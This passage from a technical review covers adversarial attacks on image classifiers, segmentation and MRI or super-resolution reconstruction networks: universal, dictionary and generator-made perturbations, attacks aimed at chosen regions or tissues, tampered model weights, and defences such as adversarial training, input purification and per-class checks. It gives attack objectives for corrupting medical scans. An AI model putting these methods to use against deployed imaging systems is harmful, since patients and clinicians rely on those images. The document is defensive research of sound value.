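The made-up networks from the discussion of Jacobians show how an attack changes from universal to per-image as the number of patterns grows. In this example, 100 images have strong directions that are all at right angles to one another. For each image, the network amplifies that image's strong direction by 10 and every other direction by 1. With L patterns, each serving 100/L images, the average squared damage is (1 + 0.99L)ε², compared with 100ε² for per-image perturbations.

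If a defender with the same 100 images can sort them by pattern, they have 100/L images to average for each pattern. The table combines the two counts. Its detection figures are the separations between clean and attacked images, in standard deviations, for the same ideal noise as before (with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels) and unrelated patterns of size 1.

| Patterns, L | Damage lost compared with per-image attack | Images per pattern | Template from sorted images, one further image | All pairs among the 100 images, unsorted |
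|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 dB | 100 | 46 | 720 |
| 5 | 12.3 dB | 20 | 34 | 138 |
| 20 | 6.8 dB | 5 | 21 | 29 |
| 100 | 0 dB | 1 | no match | 0 |

The all-pairs test adds up the correlations between the residuals of every pair of images. The images don't need to be sorted by pattern first, because pairs with the same pattern contribute a positive sum and the others average out to zero. Under ideal conditions, even 20 patterns can be clearly detected in 100 images. More images would help, since the separation grows roughly in proportion to their number.

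To recover the individual patterns, the defender has to sort the images by comparing their residuals. In this example, pairs with the same pattern differ from other pairs by 10 standard deviations, so sorting would be easy. With perturbations half as strong, the gap is 2.6 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the two averages would misjudge about one pair in ten. Comparing each image with a whole group would reduce such errors. Real residuals contain traces of the scene and the camera, so these figures are optimistic for the defender.

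The loss figures are worst-case values for a shared pattern. If all images are most sensitive to the same direction, one pattern does as much damage as many. In super-resolution, the universal attack did only slightly less damage than the per-image attack, so a set of patterns would probably add little if the aim is to degrade the image. It could add more if the aim is to change a classifier's labels, because images near different decision boundaries may need different textures.

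The effects of a set of patterns are no harder to notice than those of a single pattern. On ResNet-50, the five patterns changed 87% of labels with a budget of 6, so users would notice quickly. How visible a pattern is in a single image still depends on the budget in the same way.

### Mixtures of stored patterns

Instead of choosing one stored pattern, an attacker can mix several. Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, write the perturbation for image i as

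δᵢ = Dvᵢ

The columns of the matrix D are the stored patterns, called atoms, and the vector vᵢ says how much of each to use. Every atom has a Euclidean norm of at most 1. The search fits D and all the vectors together by minimising, for each sample image,

λ₁‖vᵢ‖₁ + λ₂‖Dvᵢ‖₂² + classification loss for a chosen wrong label

The first term favours solutions that use few atoms, and the second keeps the perturbation small. For a new image, D stays fixed and the attacker only has to find v. The search space is much smaller than in an ordinary per-image attack, but finding v still requires optimisation with the same access to the model's gradients.

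Mixing patterns can be much more efficient than choosing one from a set. Suppose a network is sensitive to one spatial frequency, but the best phase, which sets where the wave's crests fall, differs from image to image. A sine and a cosine atom can be combined to produce that wave with any phase. A set of separate patterns would need one for each phase, although five evenly spaced phases would leave an angle of at most 18° between the best wave and the nearest stored one, keeping at least 90% of the squared damage to first order.

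The number of atoms again connects the two kinds of attack. One atom gives a universal pattern whose strength and sign can vary. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so 3,072 independent atoms could produce any perturbation, and the attack would be fully per-image. Frecon and colleagues mention this connection, but they tested only eight atoms.

In a small experiment, they attacked a LeNet that classified 62.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They fitted the atoms to 128 photographs and tested them on 128 others. The atoms showed clear spatial patterns instead of noise, and one of the example attacks used only two of the eight atoms. Finding the mixture for a new image took 1.5 seconds.

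*Adversarial Dictionary Learning* reports that its dictionary offered a better balance between fooling rate and perturbation size than either a universal pattern or three standard per-image attacks. The comparison with the per-image attacks needs caution because any mixture of atoms is also a possible per-image perturbation, so a thorough per-image search with the same size limit cannot do worse. The standard attacks used smaller perturbations and often failed, which suggests their settings were not comparable. A second text with the same title reports that perturbations made from the atoms transferred well between classifiers.

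Averaging helps a defender less against mixtures than against a fixed pattern, because an atom can have positive weight in one image and negative weight in another. But the perturbations still lie in a space with very few dimensions. If eight atoms are at right angles and the weights are random, two perturbations typically have a correlation of about 0.35, positive or negative. In the ideal calculation, this puts the correlation between a typical pair of residuals 3.6 standard deviations from zero. The defender can square these values before adding them so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. With enough images, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, could recover the shared space even if the residuals average to zero.

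### A network that writes the perturbation

A generator replaces the search for each image with a second network, G, which the attacker trains once. Applied to a reconstruction model, the objective would be

maximise the average of ‖f(y + G(y)) − f(y)‖₂ over the weights of G, with ‖G(y)‖ ≤ ε

The attacker keeps the model f fixed while training G and no longer needs f afterwards. G then produces a perturbation for each new image in one forward pass.

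Poursaeed and colleagues built such generators for classifiers and for segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They used the same design for universal perturbations by giving G a fixed sample of random noise instead of the image, so that its output is always the same. This allows a comparison of universal and per-image attacks trained in similar ways. In the table below, the success rate is the fooling rate in the first three rows and the share of images or pixels given the chosen label in the others.

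| Target model | Aim | Budget | Universal | Per-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Any wrong label | 10 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG19 | Any wrong label | 10 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3 | Any wrong label | 10 | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Chosen label, average over ten classes | 10 | 52.0% | 89.1% |
| FCN-8s, street scenes | Chosen label for every pixel | 5 | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| FCN-8s, street scenes | Chosen label for every pixel | 10 | 92.1% | 96.3% |
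| FCN-8s, street scenes | Chosen label for every pixel | 20 | 97.2% | 98.2% |

On VGG16, giving the generator the input image did not improve the attack. The generator could have produced the more effective universal pattern for every image, so training evidently did not find the best perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues observe that for attacks without a chosen label, the generator converged on simple patterns that changed most predictions and included some features of the input image.

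Seeing the image helped most when the attacker wanted a particular label. A perturbation that only has to cause some error can move each image across the nearest decision boundary, but forcing a chosen label requires a specific change, which may differ a lot between images. In the segmentation results, the gap also narrowed as the budget grew, from 7.5 points at a budget of 5 to 1.0 at 20, as expected once the per-image attack has little left to gain.

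Segmentation is closer to reconstruction than classification is, because it also produces an output for every pixel. The street-scene results are therefore useful indirect evidence that one network pass can produce effective perturbations for reconstruction models. The time needed depends on the image size. A perturbation for Inception-v3 took 0.28 milliseconds on average, while one for a street scene of 1024 × 512 pixels took 133 or 336 milliseconds, depending on the generator's structure. The search by Huang and colleagues took several seconds for much smaller inputs.

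In *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020), Raj, Bresler and Li used a generator to defend a reconstruction network. They trained the generator to produce damaging perturbations of the measurements while training the network to withstand them. A generator suits this purpose because training needs a new perturbation for every example, and searching for each one separately would be slow. However, the network keeps changing during training, so the generator's success there does not show how well a generator would work against a fixed, published model.

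A generator's perturbations are as visible as others with the same budget, unless it is also trained to hide them in texture. Its effect on behaviour depends on how many images the attacker perturbs, as with any per-image attack. The statistical traces are harder to predict, because perturbations from one set of weights may have much in common. If half of each perturbation's energy came from a pattern shared by all images, two residuals would be about 5 standard deviations from the clean average in the ideal calculation, half as far as with a fixed pattern. The simple patterns in the experiments on classifiers make a shared pattern plausible, and averaging the generator's outputs over a few hundred images would show how strong it is.

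### Selectivity without classes

An MRI scan has no single class, so a selective attack on it needs a different definition. The attack might target one region of the image, one type of tissue, or one kind of structure, such as a ligament or a small lesion.

A region is the simplest case. The attacker multiplies the output error by a mask W that keeps only the chosen pixels, and subtracts a penalty for changes elsewhere:

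maximise ‖W(f(y + δ) − f(y))‖² − β‖(I − W)(f(y + δ) − f(y))‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which keeps every pixel, and β is the penalty weight. The region attack by Morshuis and colleagues used only the first term, while Buğday and colleagues also aimed to keep the image unchanged outside their target region. Both computed a new perturbation for each scan. A fixed pattern could use the same objective averaged over many scans, but its region would cover the same pixels in every scan, while the anatomy at those pixels would vary with the patient's size and position.

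The missing frequencies also limit how local a change can be. Suppose a scanner measures a random quarter of the frequencies, and an attacker alters only those to add a 20 × 20 pixel patch to a 320 × 320 image. In the zero-filled image, about a quarter of the added energy forms the patch and three quarters scatters over the whole image. The image has 256 times the patch's area, so the scattered part has about a ninth of the patch's amplitude at a typical pixel. Real scanners often skip whole lines of frequencies, which would concentrate the scatter into ghost copies or streaks. A network may suppress these or turn them into false anatomy, which could be one reason Buğday and colleagues saw distortions far outside their target.

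Selecting a tissue or a kind of structure is harder for a fixed pattern. Let Mₛ be the average of JᵀJ over scans that contain the structure, and Mₒ the average over the others. To first order, the pattern's selectivity is the ratio

δᵀMₛδ / δᵀMₒδ

For a linear method, J is the same for every scan, so the ratio is always 1. A pattern may damage one region more than another, but it adds the same error to every patient's scan, with or without the structure. A network's Jacobian depends on the image, so the ratio can differ from 1. For a pattern to do 10 dB more damage to scans with the structure, the network would have to amplify it about three times as strongly in those scans.

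Universal perturbations seem to work on super-resolution models because those models amplify much the same directions in most photographs. The more similar these directions are across photographs, the closer the ratio is to 1 and the less selective a fixed pattern can be. A model that is vulnerable to universal perturbations may therefore be hard to attack selectively, at least if the measure is damage to the picture. A network that sharpens only certain textures would be a better target for a selective attack. The ratio would be straightforward to measure on published models with the Jacobian products that Khrulkov and Oseledets used.

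Work on segmentation offers some evidence that a perturbation can target one kind of structure. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes a fixed pattern that removes pedestrians from a network's map of a street scene while leaving the rest mostly unchanged. This may not carry over to reconstruction. A segmentation network has to distinguish pedestrians from everything else, so it contains decision boundaries that a pattern can exploit, whereas a reconstruction network can restore a ligament's edges without identifying the ligament.

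If a classifier takes the reconstructed image as input, the attacker can again exploit decision boundaries. The attacker can treat the reconstruction model and the classifier as a single network and search for a class-selective pattern. Even a linear reconstruction would allow some selectivity, because the same added texture can move images of one class across a boundary while leaving images of another on their original side. The attack would need white-box access to both models, and the pattern would have to survive reconstruction without visibly spoiling the image.

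The AdvSR models achieve this kind of selectivity through their weights. In the five-class tests, accuracy on the other classes fell by at most 1.5 points, whereas fixed patterns lowered it by 13 to 20 points on the ImageNet networks they were made for. The tests differed in the number of classes, the classifiers and the place of attack, so the gap doesn't have a single explanation. One likely cause is that a network can vary the perturbation with the image, while a fixed pattern adds the same texture to every image, and that texture has to cause errors on three classes but not on the other thousand or so.

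## Defences and which attacks they cover

A per-image attacker is free to choose the same perturbation for every image, so every universal perturbation within a budget is also an allowed per-image one. A defence that limits the damage from the worst per-image perturbations therefore limits the damage from the worst universal one too, for the same norm and budget. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, state this as two inequalities about a model's average loss:

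clean loss ≤ loss under the worst universal perturbation ≤ loss under the worst per-image perturbations

The limit on the right also covers dictionaries, generators and sets of patterns, because each gives every image a perturbation within the budget.

A guarantee against universal perturbations does not imply one against per-image perturbations. In the made-up example of 100 images whose strong directions are all at right angles to each other, the best shared perturbation causes about 2% of the squared damage that the per-image ones cause. A developer could therefore guarantee that network's robustness to universal perturbations while every image remained vulnerable to its own perturbation.

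A guarantee also covers only the loss it was proved for. A bound on reconstruction error does not limit a downstream classifier's mistakes unless the classifier tolerates errors of that size.

### Why surviving an attack is not a guarantee

Researchers can calculate the largest possible change in the output of a fixed formula such as bicubic interpolation. For deep networks, they usually run an attack and report the damage, which shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

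Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, trained the deblurring network Restormer to resist attacks and then tested it. Under an iterative gradient-sign attack with a budget of 8 grey levels, its output had a PSNR of 24.50 dB after 5 steps, 23.50 dB after 10 and 21.58 dB after 20. Nothing suggests that the decline stops at 20 steps.

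The choice of attack can matter even more. *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that repair photographs from cameras mounted under a phone's display. DISCNet's output stayed at 30.17 dB under an iterative gradient attack but fell to 15.16 dB under the Carlini-Wagner attack. SimBA, which uses no gradients and only tries random changes and checks the output, lowered it to 20.58 dB. These attacks limit the perturbation in different ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the iterative gradient attack was probably weak, since SimBA did more damage without gradients.

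A model that withstands a short per-image search could still fail against a long universal one. In the CT experiment by Gandikota and colleagues, the universal patterns did more damage than the per-image perturbations, apparently because the per-image searches were so short.

### Training on the worst change

Adversarial training adds the attack to the training process. For a reconstruction model with weights θ, it tries to solve a min-max problem:

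minimise over θ the average of max ‖f_θ(y + δ) − x‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training alternates between the two parts:

1. Take a small batch of inputs y with their true images x.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search for a damaging perturbation δ for each input.
3. Keep the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights so that f(y + δ) moves closer to x.
4. Take a new batch and search again, because the old perturbations may not suit the new weights.

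The loss has to use the true image. If it compared only the network's outputs for attacked and clean inputs, the network could reach zero loss by returning the same grey image for every input.

The second step, the search, takes most of the computing time. A five-step search needs five extra forward and backward passes for every weight update, so many developers use only one or two steps. Raj and colleagues trained a generator to replace the search. Agnihotri and colleagues used a single step with the full budget of 8, and left half of each batch unperturbed so that the network kept training on clean images.

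The table gives each network's PSNR under attack, in decibels against the true image. The attack is a 20-step attack for the three deblurring networks and the gradient attack by Song and colleagues for the other two.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 30.25 | 7.58 | 21.58 |
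| Baseline | 32.48 | 30.37 | 7.85 | 12.24 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 29.91 | 5.95 | 12.73 |
| DISCNet | 35.24 | 34.08 | 30.17 | 30.18 |
| UFormer | 18.80 | 18.82 | 17.22 | 18.19 |

Adversarial training improved Restormer's results under attack by 14 dB but reduced its quality on clean images by 1.7 dB. Baseline and NAFNet, simplified versions of Restormer, lost more clean quality and gained much less under attack. DISCNet lost more than 1 dB on clean images and gained almost nothing under attack, although Song and colleagues describe its robustness as improved. They also found that DISCNet and UFormer still deteriorated badly under the Carlini-Wagner attack after adversarial training.

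Agnihotri and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the deblurring networks to the activation function and the type of attention. After adversarial training, a variant with the standard ReLU activation function reached 21.84 dB, about the same as Restormer. But the restored images were still clearly blurry after these fixes. Some of the robustness may come from weaker deblurring, because a network that sharpens less also amplifies the perturbation less.

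Adversarial training reduced quality on clean images much less in super-resolution. *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (Yue, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a network called CDC on photographs taken at different focal lengths, using two-step perturbations with a budget of 6. Quality on clean images fell by only 0.06 dB. Under a ten-step attack with a budget of 8, adversarial training raised the output from 18.98 to 22.13 dB, still about 7 dB below the clean result.

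### Does robustness have to cost quality?

For one simple problem, the answer is yes. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, analysed a linear denoiser for signals that lie in a known subspace. The best robust denoiser projects the data onto that subspace and then shrinks the result towards zero, and it shrinks more as the perturbation budget ε grows. If the signal has an average energy of 1 and the noise within the subspace has energy s, the expected squared error on clean data is

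s / (1 + s − ε²)

for any ε below 1. This error rises with ε, so more robustness always means worse clean results.

The following figures use s = 0.1. The worst-case columns compare the ordinary denoiser with the one designed for that budget.

| Squared budget, ε² | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, robust | Worst-case error, ordinary | Worst-case error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.347 | 0.331 |
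| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.167 | 0.892 | 0.749 |

At the larger perturbation budget, the robust denoiser has 83% more error than the ordinary one on clean data and only 16% less in the worst case, which is a poor trade-off. The ordinary denoiser never amplifies a perturbation, so a defence can do little to improve it. A deep network can amplify perturbations many times over, which probably explains why Restormer had much more room to improve.

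Krainovic and colleagues also prove that, in this linear problem, adding the right amount of random noise to the data during training, which they call jittering, produces the same robust denoiser without any attack. In experiments with U-Nets, jittering worked as well as adversarial training for denoising and took far less computation. It also helped with deblurring and accelerated MRI, but adversarial training could do better there. This fits Genzel and colleagues' suspicion that noiseless training data causes some of the instability.

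MRI researchers have mostly used adversarial training to make models reliable, with defence against attackers a secondary concern. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020), an early example, describes physical attacks on MRI as nearly impossible. *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022) searches for harmful small spatial transformations as well as added perturbations, and reports better results than either ordinary or standard adversarial training. A slight rotation can change many pixels by more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, so a guarantee for small added perturbations would not cover the rotations that Morshuis and colleagues used to blur a ligament.

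*On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) perturbs the scanner's sampling pattern during training, rather than the data, to help a model cope with scans from other settings. For scans that sample whole lines of frequencies, the method swaps the measured and skipped lines that most affect the loss. These perturbations do not imitate a specific scanner fault. Training on them may make a model less dependent on one sampling pattern, but it does not guarantee robustness to perturbed measurements.

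### Training on a shared change

If the defender is only concerned about universal perturbations, training against every per-image perturbation may reduce quality on clean images more than necessary. Ideally, the defender would train against the worst universal perturbation, but finding a new one after every weight update would take far too long.

Mummadi and colleagues compromise by splitting each batch into groups of s images and searching for one perturbation per group. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. Each time s doubles, the worst-case loss stays the same or falls, because each perturbation must work on more images, but it never falls below the loss under the worst universal perturbation. Larger groups therefore bring training closer to the universal threat. The search takes about as long as in ordinary adversarial training. In their test, it took 189 seconds per pass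 through the data, compared with 3,118 and 3,840 seconds for two earlier defences against universal patterns.

Robustness here means the smallest budget at which a search found a universal pattern that caused 75% errors. On 200 ImageNet classes, that budget was 8.4 grey levels for the undefended classifier. Training with groups of 32 raised it to 15.0 with no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 when accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. Patterns that strong are plainly visible. As with all such tests, a better search might succeed with a smaller budget.

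The clearest evidence that this protection is narrower comes from a segmentation network for street scenes. The table shows the smallest attack budgets found to succeed, in grey levels. On clean images, both defended networks scored about 45% on the usual overlap measure, compared with 49.3% for the undefended one.

| Attack | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
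|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, towards a chosen scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, any errors | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Per-image | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

Shared training nearly doubled the protection against universal patterns but roughly halved it against per-image perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues explain that a per-image perturbation can weaken edges that are already in the picture, whereas a universal pattern is the same for every picture, so it can't target those edges and can only add structure. A network trained on shared perturbations learns mainly to ignore added structure.

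Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, started from a faster method that keeps a single pattern throughout training and updates it together with the weights. They report that this adds no computing time to ordinary training. They noticed that a universal pattern harms some classes much more than others. On CIFAR-10, one pattern damaged every class except birds. They therefore kept a separate pattern for each class, so that the network trains on more varied patterns. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 classifier with a budget of 8.

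| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, universal pattern | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 20.9 | 76.5 | 6.6 |
| Per-image adversarial | 83.8 | 82.6 | 56.2 | 54.7 |
| One shared pattern | 93.7 | 88.5 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| One pattern per class | 93.6 | 93.0 | 70.3 | 68.2 |

Per-image training protected well against the universal pattern, as expected from the inequalities, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 6 points for class-wise training. Benz and colleagues did not test their networks against per-image attacks, so class-wise training may well give less protection against them.

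*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) describes a way to repair a trained classifier without computing any universal perturbation. The paper reports that these perturbations make a few neurons dominate the classifier's later layers, which lowers the entropy of the activity there. The method perturbs clean images until the entropy drops in the same way, then fine-tunes the network to label those images correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes on average.

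Across seven classifiers, Democratic Training cut the share of images that universal patterns pushed to a chosen label from 79.4% to 2.8%, and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, left 81.6% of attacked images correctly labeled, compared with 69.3% for Democratic Training, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. The main experiments seem to have reused patterns computed before Democratic Training repaired the classifiers. Patterns fitted to the repaired classifiers would be a harder test.

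The experiments above did not test any of these three methods on reconstruction models. Shared training would be easy to adapt, since it only requires replacing the label loss with the distance from the true image. It might help super-resolution networks more than classifiers, because super-resolution networks seem to amplify much the same directions in most photographs. Once training had reduced this amplification, however, the directions that remained vulnerable would probably differ between images, and a per-image attacker could still use them. Democratic Training is a less obvious fit, because a pattern that spoils texture has no class whose features could dominate the network, so the entropy might not drop at all.

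### Cleaning or randomising the input

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the network. In super-resolution, a defender can suppress high frequencies, but the network uses them to infer fine texture.

Yue and colleagues tried to limit this loss by randomising the removal. Their method converts the image, or features inside the network, to spatial frequencies with a discrete cosine transform. It draws a random cutoff for each use, keeps every frequency below it, and randomly erases some of those above it. It is meant to erase the highest frequencies most often, but the printed formula does the opposite, apparently by mistake. A small detector checks the input first, and the method skips the erasure if the image looks clean.

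The table shows the PSNR of CDC's output, in decibels against the true image.

| Defence | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.33 | 23.05 | 18.98 |
| Adversarial training | 29.27 | 23.78 | 22.13 |
| Fixed erasure | 28.27 | 24.28 | 21.80 |
| Random erasure | 28.56 | 25.81 | 23.97 |
| Random erasure and adversarial training | 28.45 | 27.67 | 26.73 |
| The same, with the detector | 29.30 | 27.65 | 26.88 |

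Without the detector, random erasure reduced quality on clean images by 0.77 dB and fixed erasure by 1.06 dB. These averages over whole photographs probably understate the damage to fine textures such as fabric and foliage. The detector recovered almost all of the loss, but it is also a new weak point, because an adversarial image that it wrongly accepts as clean skips erasure. Yue and colleagues did not attack the detector during training. An attacker who averages gradients over many random draws may also do better against random erasure than a ten-step search without averaging.

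Song and colleagues clean the input with a diffusion model. They add enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then use the model to remove the noise step by step. This raised DISCNet's output quality under the gradient attack from 30.17 to 31.25 dB but lowered it on clean inputs from 35.24 to 32.77 dB. One reason is that the diffusion model was trained on high-quality photographs, so it also removes some of the degradation that DISCNet was trained to correct. After fine-tuning on images cleaned this way, DISCNet reached 34.94 dB on clean inputs and 32.17 dB under attack, both better than with adversarial training. The proper test would be an attack computed through the diffusion model and DISCNet together, which Song and colleagues do not describe. In medical imaging, a diffusion model may also remove a small lesion when it redraws an image to look typical.

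These methods do not depend on whether images share a perturbation, so in principle they apply to both kinds of attack. A universal pattern can also be removed with less damage to the image, because a defender who has recovered it by averaging can subtract it. In the ideal example with noise of 5 grey levels and a pattern of 1 grey level, averaging 400 residuals leaves an error of 0.25 grey levels in the estimate. Subtracting the estimate would then remove about three quarters of the pattern's amplitude and barely change the detail in each photograph. This is only a calculation, and traces of scenes and the camera's own fixed pattern would make subtraction harder in practice. Subtraction does not help against unrelated per-image perturbations.

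### When the model itself is the attack

All these defences assume that the attacker changes the input to an untampered model. A tampered model causes harm without any perturbation (δ = 0), so there is nothing to remove from the input or for the model to resist. Democratic Training is meant for third-party models, but Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker only perturbs inputs. A low reconstruction error would not rule out tampering either, as the five-class AdvSR version of SwinIR showed.

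Hardening the downstream classifier might help, because the tampered model's change reaches the classifier as a perturbation of its input. A robustness guarantee for the classifier would apply if that change stayed within the guarantee's perturbation budget, but the attacker chooses the size of the change. The AdvSR experiments did not include a hardened classifier.

The simplest precaution is to check where the weights come from. Comparing a file's cryptographic hash with the developer's published value shows whether somebody replaced or altered the file, but not whether the developer was honest or trained on poisoned data. This check is standard for software, but none of the experiments on super-resolution attacks evaluated it.

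A defender can also run the same images through the suspect model and a trusted one, then compare the labels a classifier gives the outputs. This should be more informative than comparing pixels, which is unlikely to work well because two clean models may produce quite different textures. In the five-class AdvSR experiments, the classifier usually mistook war planes for tractor trailers after a tampered model had processed them, but rarely after a clean one. If the defender has no trusted model, bicubic interpolation could serve as a rough substitute. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues made this comparison to measure their attack; it has not been tried as a defence on models of unknown origin.

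The third check is accuracy by class. With 1,000 equally common classes, an attack that completely ruins one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A defender of the 43-class system in the Oak Ridge experiment could test 20 labeled images per class, 860 in all, and raise an alarm if the classifier gets 10 or fewer right in any class. If every class normally has 82% accuracy, as war planes do, the chance of a false alarm in at least one class is about 5%. The subtler tampered model, which labeled 36% of war planes correctly, would trigger the alarm about 94% of the time. The war plane accuracies were measured in the experiment, but the alarm rates are calculated from them and the procedure is untested.

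Checking by class works only if the test includes the class under attack, and it cannot find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test images. The spectral detector of Reid and colleagues needs no labels, and they have tested it on AdvSR, but it can fail on a type of network it was not trained on. For medical scans, the equivalent of a class might be a diagnosis or a type of injury, so a hospital would have to check separately how well the model preserves torn ligaments or small lesions.
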